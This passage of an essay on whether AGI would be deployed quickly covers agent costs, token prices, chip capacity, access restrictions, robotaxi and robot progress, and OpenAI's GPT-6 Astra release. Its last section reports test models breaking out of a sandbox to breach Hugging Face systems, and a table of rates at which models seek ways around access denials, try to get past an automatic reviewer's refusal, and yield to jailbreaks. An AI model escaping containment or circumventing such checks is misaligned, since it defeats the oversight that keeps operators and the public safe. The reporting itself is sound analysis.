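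It is harder to save money by using agents on long tasks. *Agent economics*, a forum post from February 2026, combines the cost of retries with Ord's half-life formula. Each extra half-life of task length doubles the number of attempts needed, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to the length. The post concludes that the length of task worth giving to an agent has a sharp limit, and that cheaper computing can't shift it much. Suppose that, for each hour of work in the task, a person costs $100 and each attempt by the agent costs $5, and that checking is free. The agent is then cheaper on tasks up to about 4.3 half-lives long. If its price fell tenfold, the limit would rise to 7.6 half-lives, a bigger shift than the post's conclusion suggests. Doubling the half-life instead would extend the longest worthwhile task slightly more. A firm can also split a long task into parts and check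 each one, so that a failure spoils only one part.

Checkers miss things as well. If a checker passes a share *m* of bad results, and each of these does *L* dollars of damage, the expected cost of an accepted result becomes

$$C=\frac{\text{run}+\text{check}+(1-p)\,m\,L}{p+(1-p)\,m}$$

where the denominator is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, rightly or wrongly. Keep the success rate at 50%, let the checker miss one bad return in ten, and suppose that each missed error costs $10,000 in penalties and repairs. One accepted return in eleven is now wrong. Runs and checks come to $127 per accepted return and the expected damage to $909, so the agent that seemed to cost $140 really costs $1,036. The saving disappears as soon as a missed error costs more than $3,000.

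A fair comparison also includes the cost of human mistakes. If one in a hundred of the person's returns contains a $10,000 error, the person's average cost per return is $500 once errors are included. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time, with the same checker, costs about $81 on the same basis. By contrast, a firm that wants ideas for an advertising slogan loses almost nothing from a bad one and may reasonably skip the checking.

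### Falling prices and rising bills

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. Rereading text that Fable 5.2 has already processed costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which matters for agents because they go back over the same files at every step. Anthropic had already cut that charge by 75% in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

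Prices per task vary much more. *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, a post on an investor's blog, reports a test by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. Harvey gave the open model Kimi K2.6 some extra training and ran it on 100 legal tasks. It fully passed 15% of them for a total of $84, or $5.60 per success. Anthropic's Opus passed 14% for $954, or $68 per success. But someone also has to check which tasks succeeded. If a lawyer's check costs $50 per attempt, the cost per success rises to $339 for Kimi and $425 for Opus, which makes Kimi only about a fifth cheaper.

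The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen very fast. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman give the latest estimate, based on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, faster than the price of electricity or DNA sequencing ever fell. An older estimate, in Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark.

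Better chips explain only a small part of this. Their performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Much of the rest comes from training small models to imitate large ones and from getting answers in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, another needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

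If prices fall 13-fold a year, a system that first does a job at 100 times an acceptable price becomes affordable in under two years. If they fall fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch's February 2026 estimate, it takes nearly three. The wait for dependable work may be longer, because Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. There may also be a size below which no model makes a good agent.

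*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, with the price of economy models halving every 1.1 years. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, because models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as those that don't.

Total spending can rise even when the price per token falls. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord defined an agent's "hourly" cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours that task takes a human. Using a METR chart of performance against spending, Ord found that each model had a task length at which its work was cheapest per hour, with costs ranging from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond that length, each further gain required a larger increase in spending.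 GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. An agent also fails half the time at its full horizon, so an hour of successful work costs about twice as much.

Ord concluded that real-world use would lag further and further behind the METR trend. The evidence for this is moderate at best, because the chart covered few models and the costs for OpenAI's models were estimates that Ord suspected might be several times too high. Epoch replied that every model in the analysis was state of the art at its release, so the analysis leaves out how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. The two findings are broadly compatible. The longest tasks a new model can do may cost as much as a person would, and a year or so later they may cost a tenth of that, but anyone who always wants the newest ability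 keeps paying the high price.

Customers also find more uses for models as prices fall. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, estimates that an agent needs 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. If the price per token fell tenfold while a firm moved to agents that used 30 times as many tokens, its bill would triple. In an extreme case, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

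### Enough chips for a workforce?

Even if a system is affordable, computing capacity limits how much it can be used. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Jaime Sevilla worked out how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If each request contains 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical for a coding agent, the chips could generate 6 billion tokens a second, or about 520 trillion a day. With 128,000 tokens, as in long agent sessions, they could generate only 500 million a second, or 43 trillion a day.

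According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which comes to 0.8 to 8 million over an eight-hour day. Some engineers use more. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Dividing the chips' daily output by these daily amounts gives the number of AI workers the chips could support.

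| Output tokens per worker per day | Workers, 25,000-token requests | Workers, 128,000-token requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 650 million | 54 million |
| 8 million | 65 million | 5.4 million |
| 25 million | 21 million | 1.7 million |

The table's highest answer is nearly 400 times its lowest, so the table is useful only for orders of magnitude. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the figures in the middle row would rise to about 300 million and 25 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI separately estimated, based on the supply of memory, that chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once.

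For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers and more than 3 billion workers in total. Kimi K2.6 is only about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025, and the calculation covers only work that such models can do. If an AGI-level system needed ten times as much computing for a day's work, the figures in the middle row would fall to 30 million and 2.5 million. Those would be enough to staff a large profession, or part of one, but far too few for most of the world's intellectual work.

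The estimate also assumes that every chip runs these workers, though other users want chips too. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that supply is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens roughly tenfold. At those rates, even a sixfold surplus would disappear in about 20 months. They expect the price of the largest models to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones, and note that Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours. Their demand figures are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. Still, the first system that could do most intellectual work would probably go to whoever could pay the most. Everyone else would have to wait for new data centres, the largest of which take about two years to build, or for more efficient models, which would probably come sooner.

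### Who gets to use it

People may lack access to an AI system for different reasons. Anthropic withholds some of its models' abilities for safety, and could release them with better safeguards. Better safeguards won't remove quotas at peak hours, which come from a shortage of chips. A small charity may have permission to use Fable 5.2 but be unable to afford to run it all day. American export controls may prevent a Chinese company from buying enough chips even if it has the money.

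A developer's policies can also prevent or delay the use of a model. By default, Anthropic keeps data from anyone who uses a Fable model for 30 days for safety monitoring, though it currently exempts eligible customers. Without an exemption, an accounting firm that has promised its clients that nobody will keep their data could not use the model on that data. OpenAI turned GPT-6 Astra off by default for large organisations, so employees had to wait for an administrator to turn it on.

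Anthropic restricts access to its best model for safety by offering it in two versions. In spring 2026 the company judged Claude Mythos Preview so disruptive that no existing safeguards were good enough, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the release of a public version less than three months later. This version, Fable 5, came with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the less restricted version, Mythos 5, went first to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

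The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable. When its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable model usually answers instead. Security teams and life scientists whose work the safeguards disrupt can apply to Anthropic for verification. Those who pass get Mythos or looser safeguards.

Most other users lose little. On a benchmark of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. An accountant probably gets almost all of the model's capability. Biologists may find that harmless questions set off the filters, and Anthropic has had to revise Fable's biology safeguards to reduce these false alarms. For this model, the gap between the milestone and public release was under three months for most work and is longer for the restricted fields.

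The clearest figures on differences between countries are for computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Horinger's capacity is equivalent to roughly 105,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.5 million for Colossus 2. Comparing two sites doesn't show how the countries compare overall, but demand for chips in China is strong enough to support smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

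AI use is already concentrated. An equal split of the 520 trillion tokens a day in the estimate above would give each person on Earth about 63,000. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that Meta's employees use around 1 million each, or 16 times as much.

A single world price also favours rich countries. Suppose wages are a fifth as high, so that a person does the $400 job for $80 and checks a result for $10, while a run still costs $20. The break-even success rate rises from 17.5% to 30/80, or 37.5%. An agent that saves money in Zurich may therefore lose money in Dhaka, even if both cities have equal access to it.

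### Protection or concentration of power

Anthropic defends its restrictions by arguing that people could misuse a model this capable to launch wide-reaching cyberattacks or build dangerous bioweapons. Giving it to defenders first lets them find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, and Anthropic reports that its models have already helped to secure critically important software. So far there is no sign of a wave of attacks. Polls for Epoch AI in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5 came out. We would expect this result if the safeguards worked, but also if the danger had been small all along. A poll of individuals could also easily miss attacks on companies.

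Critics answer that the same restrictions slow defenders. A security team often writes a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a weakness, to show that a flaw is real and to test the repair. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a rule against writing these programs, which it planned to loosen for defenders within weeks. It acknowledged that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. A large bank can apply for verified access and wait, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may not have time to do so. Attackers can also get help from models without such safeguards.

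How long a restriction can protect the public depends on how soon those other models catch up. As *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026, Emberson and Jack Edwards found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the closed frontier by about four months in general ability since January. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI. *Epoch AI’s top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concluded that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Restriction therefore gives defenders a head start of some months, and its value depends on how much they fix in that time. This is a stronger reason to verify many defenders quickly than to keep the public waiting once the head start has run out.

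OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford and obtain the most capable agents, AI could compound the advantages they already have. (OpenAI earns money from wide access, so it has an interest in giving this warning.) Even when the lag is only a few months, those with early access can stay ahead for as long as progress continues, because each new model renews their lead. A rival who downloads an open model also still needs the chips to run it. Much therefore depends on who chooses the early users. Anthropic chooses them for Mythos 5.2, and a drug company that it approves may be competing with one that it turns down.

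## Physical work, from self-driving cars to robots

The third premise is that ability at a computer extends to physical work. Its importance depends on how AGI is defined. Under the many definitions that leave out physical skill, a system could be an AGI without being able to pick up a cup, and every robot built afterwards would count as further development. If the definition includes physical work, as Minsky's did, AGI has not been reached until the robots work. The gap between AGI and deployment then looks shorter, but the engineering takes just as long.

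In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Working from home is only roughly the same as working at a computer, and many people who can't work from home, such as nurses and electricians, spend part of the day at one. Still, the estimate suggests that an AGI confined to computers, however dependable and cheap, could not fully take over the jobs that pay more than half of American wages.

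### From the first long drive to the first taxi

Engineers have been publicly trying to automate driving for longer than any other physical job, and the history of their attempts is unusually well documented. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. In 1995, the Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brake.

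The 1995 trip was a milestone only for staying in lane, so the early 2010s are a better starting date for driving as a whole. Brooks rode in one of Google's cars in 2012, out onto Highway 101 and safely back to the office. Andrej Karpathy, who later led self-driving at Tesla for five years, had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought the product was close. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The gap between demonstration and public service was therefore 25 years counting from the cross-country trip, or six to eight counting from the rides that impressed experts.

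Waymo expanded slowly at first, then faster. It needed about four years to reach its first four cities, but by September 2026 it served the public in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it began adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In September it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

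Even so, robotaxis do very little of the country's driving. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, a distance Americans together drive in about 50 minutes.

### What took so long

An ordinary trip contains few surprises, so a car can give many perfect demonstrations and still be dangerous. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free self-driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. At that rate, a passenger would still have a 97% chance of finishing a ten-mile ride without a crash.

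Karpathy describes the work between such a ride and a product as a series of nines. A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, 99.9% the third, and each takes about the same amount of work. If a nine takes *T* years, the time needed to bring a failure rate down from *f*₀ to *f*₁ is

$$t=T\,\log_{10}\frac{f_0}{f_1}$$

Karpathy thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which makes *T* about two. A system that crashes 1,000 times too often is three nines short, so at that pace it would need another five to seven and a half years. This is one engineer's rule of thumb, and he wasn't sure of the count. But it explains how people who had seen a perfect drive could sincerely predict the wrong date.

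Waymo avoided some of the difficulty by narrowing the task. Its cars carry many expensive sensors and, according to Quartz (2026), travel only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Karpathy credits the sensors with Waymo's early start but considers Tesla's approach easier to scale. But Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that by mid-2026 Tesla's robotaxis still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

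People also still help Waymo's cars. Brooks counts three groups: customer agents who answer passengers' calls; remote staff who give the car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power; and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. Karpathy suspects that companies have moved drivers out of sight more than they have removed them. This would be a serious objection if each car needed its own helper, but one person answering occasional questions could serve many cars. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, therefore considers the rate of human intervention the industry's key measure.

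Cost and permits added to the delay. Karpathy attributed the small number of Waymo's cars in 2025 mainly to poor economics. The cars now drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, so the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover the cost of almost two. In 2016, California still required a trained driver behind the wheel, so no company could have run a driverless service there, however good its car was.

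Development work has also continued after deployment. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams in San Francisco as crowds gathered for the fireworks.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The number of miles, *n*, that the cars must cover without a death to show this with 95% confidence follows from the formula behind the rule of three, with miles in place of trials:

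$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})}\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate equals the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years.

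Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before launch. Waymo therefore had to open its service before anyone could know its death rate, and most of the evidence on severe crashes came from trips with paying passengers. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to assess the injury rate.

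Waymo's 271.3 million miles nearly match RAND's number, but they don't complete the proof. RAND's calculation requires that no deaths occur, and it uses a national average that includes freeways and country roads. It also assumes that the fleet stays the same, but Waymo has changed its cars and software over that distance.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. In a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, compared the cars with human drivers across eleven types of crash. They took the human rates from police records. Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026, with these results:

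| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

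The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. This may be why the gain is smallest for rear-end collisions, since even a careful driver can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

The result depends partly on how the human benchmark is calculated. About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the reduction in injuries would be about 74%, which is still large. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison covers only surface streets because the human figures exclude freeways. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a sober, alert driver.

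Waymo's own researchers carried out these studies, although they used crash reports that the law requires and the government publishes. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers took the reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

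The two sources agree less closely on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Some of the difference must come from counting different crashes over different years, and some may come from Waymo's adjustment for districts. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above human drivers' rate, but the sample was small.

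Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The mix is consistent with the large reductions that Waymo's researchers found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, but it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

Together, the studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where Waymo operates. They don't show that driverless cars in general are safe, as the test of Autoware makes clear.

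### Robots that have to touch things

A robotaxi can do its job without touching anything except the road, but a robot that helps an old man out of bed or hangs up a shirt has to constantly touch things with the right force.

General-purpose robots made progress in 2025. Physical Intelligence published a model called π0.5 that controlled two-armed wheeled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company acknowledged that the robots still made many mistakes. University of Pennsylvania researchers tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in their own laboratory and found that the robot completed, on average, a little over 40% of a task across more than 300 trials. Factory robots did narrower tasks. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, reported that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about eleven months.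 This shows that the robots could sustain one job for a long time, but it doesn't show that they could switch to others.

Brooks found in mid-2026 that little had changed. No laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. The homes used in demonstrations had wide, clear walkways and no people in them. Nobody had a robot that could repeatedly put an elderly person to bed, wash them or help them use the toilet. Brooks has relevant experience, having co-founded a company that put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, but also runs a firm that sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.

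Brooks makes the fullest sceptical case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, from September 2025, and bases it on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and the task took four times as long, although she could still see everything and feel the rest of her hand.

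Robots have very little sense of touch, and hardly anyone is recording touch data. Speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeeded partly because engineers had already spent a century learning to store and transmit sound, pictures and text. No such technology exists for touch. Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids mainly on video of people at work, which doesn't capture the forces involved. In the other common method, a person steers the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds, hundreds of times, until a neural network can imitate it. This works for folding towels, which needs only a pinch grip and an accuracy of one to three centimetres, but much less well for buttoning a shirt.

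Brooks does see promising work on better data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove-like device with a robot hand fixed beside the wearer's own. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the resistance they meet, while sensors on the robot hand record what it touches.

Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. For instance, she cannot find an object by feel inside a bag. Another reader recalled that sceptics once said machines could never master language from text alone, without experience of what the words refer to. They were wrong, and robots might likewise learn dexterity from enough video. But robots have no training data comparable to the internet text that language models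 learned from.

The other problem is that humanoid robots can hurt people when they fall. Today's humanoids stay upright by pumping energy through stiff, powerful legs, which can strike whatever is nearby when the robot loses its balance. Larger humanoids are more dangerous than small ones because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so it hits the floor with about sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Safety standards for industrial robots do not yet cover humanoids working near people, so companies keep them in separate work areas. A commenter from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, told Brooks that a 24-month plan to let it out of those areas was conservative, but Brooks did not believe this.

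### Could AGI speed this up?

Estimates of the remaining time differ widely. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that robots run on, said that useful humanoids were a few years away, as Scientific American reported. That September, Brooks predicted that even the first profitable humanoids with minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread and that hardware takes longer.

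People did the engineering in all of those periods. Someone who expects AGI soon can reply that it would do the work of millions of expert engineers at computers, designing better hands and touch sensors much faster, training the robots in simulation, and then planning the factories. Brooks dismisses a milder form of this reply, that technology cycles are getting shorter, as the old mistake of thinking that this time is different. History is a sensible starting point, but his answer doesn't address how AGI would speed up the work. If robots were held back mainly by a lack of skilled engineering labour, a huge supply of it should matter.

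General AI would probably help most with design and software, and less with anything that needs a physical trial. Simulation already helps robots learn to walk, because a simulator can represent a rigid leg on a floor quite well. A simulator for dexterity has to reproduce how cloth bunches and how skin gives way, and the measurements for that have to come from real hands. Somebody also has to run a new finger joint for months to find out whether it wears out.

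Production could grow fast once a design works. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI would first direct human workers in building factories, and that robots would later build more robots. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if the stock doubles annually and five if it doubles every six months. Either way, robots would reach a large share of physical jobs well before the half-century that Brooks thinks a technology needs to reshape the economy, although this growth can start only when there is a robot good enough to mass-produce.

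Price is a weaker obstacle than it may seem. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks argues that machines that move real loads can't shrink as computer chips did, and that their price might at best fall by a factor of four. But a robot that costs $100,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for five years costs $5 an hour before power and repairs. If it could do a warehouse worker's job, it would be cheap in a rich country even if its price never fell. Brooks (2025) notes in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* that smartphones, electric scooters and smart appliances have already made cameras, motors and processors cheap for robot makers.

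Mass production would also make it easier to prove that robots are safe. Suppose regulators want to know that a home robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, that takes 30 million hours without such an injury. A hundred robots working 4,000 hours a year would need 75 years, while 10,000 would need nine months. But, as with Waymo's cars, somebody has to let the robots work near people before the evidence is in. Careful companies would start in fenced-off areas and undemanding jobs, and better engineers could shorten that stage but not eliminate it.

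### What driving can tell us about office work

Karpathy sees the same gap between demonstration and product in serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Running many agents at once makes such mistakes more frequent. A thousand agents working round the clock at a human pace would do about twelve years of one person's office work every day. A mistake that a careful employee makes once in a 40-year career would then happen every three or four days.

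Each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, may well take less time to reach in desk work than in driving. Under Ord's half-life formula, a tenfold cut on tasks of a given length takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon. That is about 14 months at the pace METR has measured since 2023, compared with roughly two years at Tesla. The formula fits only loosely, so the real figure for desk work could be longer.

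Self-driving engineers also spent years on basic perception and on giving the car some common sense about its surroundings. Today's general models come with much of that, so moving one from tax returns to insurance claims might be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city than like starting again in 2009. Karpathy accepts part of this argument but thinks people overestimate how much the models already provide. He does agree that software spreads far more easily than anything physical, since a firm that wants another agent doesn't have to buy another car.

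The biggest difference is that people can review office work before it is used. Nobody can check a left turn before a driverless car makes it, so the car needs nearly all its nines of reliability on its first day without a driver. A firm whose accountants read every AI-prepared tax return can start with far fewer nines, but if it wants to stop reading them, it needs reliability much closer to what Waymo needs.

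## The work done before GPT-6 Astra was released

Premise 4 is that a capable system is safe to release. GPT-6 Astra is a good test of this because OpenAI's president thought the model might be AGI, but the company still delayed its release for weeks while working on safeguards.

### Who said that AGI had arrived

Greg Brockman made his statement about AGI at a press briefing on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he said only "it might be about this model" on whether Astra marked AGI's arrival. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term once had legal force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer triggered anything in a contract.

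Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The complaint also applies to Brockman, who named no test either. Huang also had a commercial interest, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. Earlier in the year he had already declared AGI achieved, defining it modestly as an agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World.

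Forrester, a research firm, accepts that AGI has arrived and objects that several of Marcus's requirements describe something closer to superintelligence. Academics quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* doubt that anyone can settle whether AGI has arrived, because there is no agreed test.

Assessing premise 4 does not require deciding whether Astra is an AGI. If it is, its release tests the premise directly. If it isn't, a system weaker than AGI already needed a good deal of work before release, and a stronger one would need less only if alignment improved faster than capability.

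### From the first warning to the release

The work began with an accident involving models other than Astra. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had relied on the sandbox to contain them. That same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described suspending staff access to another model, built for very long tasks, after it failed in ways that the existing tests had missed.

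OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face breach by stopping research runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then checked each run before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking.

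OpenAI made those signs public on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. The framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development, regardless of release plans.

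In its voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. The company could reply that it had not yet rated Astra Critical, or that it had already specified the safeguards, but outsiders can't easily check the second claim.

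By 18 August the two-week pause was over, though the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it formally rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and in the same announcement judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later a limited set of organisations got the model, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers due to follow over the coming days. The public warning and the first release were 27 days apart. (OpenAI also told the White House about the delay.)

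### Changes to the model

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for harmful hacking help, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It also trained the model to stay within the scope of its task. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

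| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreak requests for hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get past a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the default rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour per 10,000 replayed coding tasks | 13.5 | 6.3 |

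The gains are large, but several of the remaining failure rates are high by the standards of the accounting firm in earlier sections. At a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who tries ten disguised requests has about a 59% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. That is why OpenAI put other defences behind the refusals.

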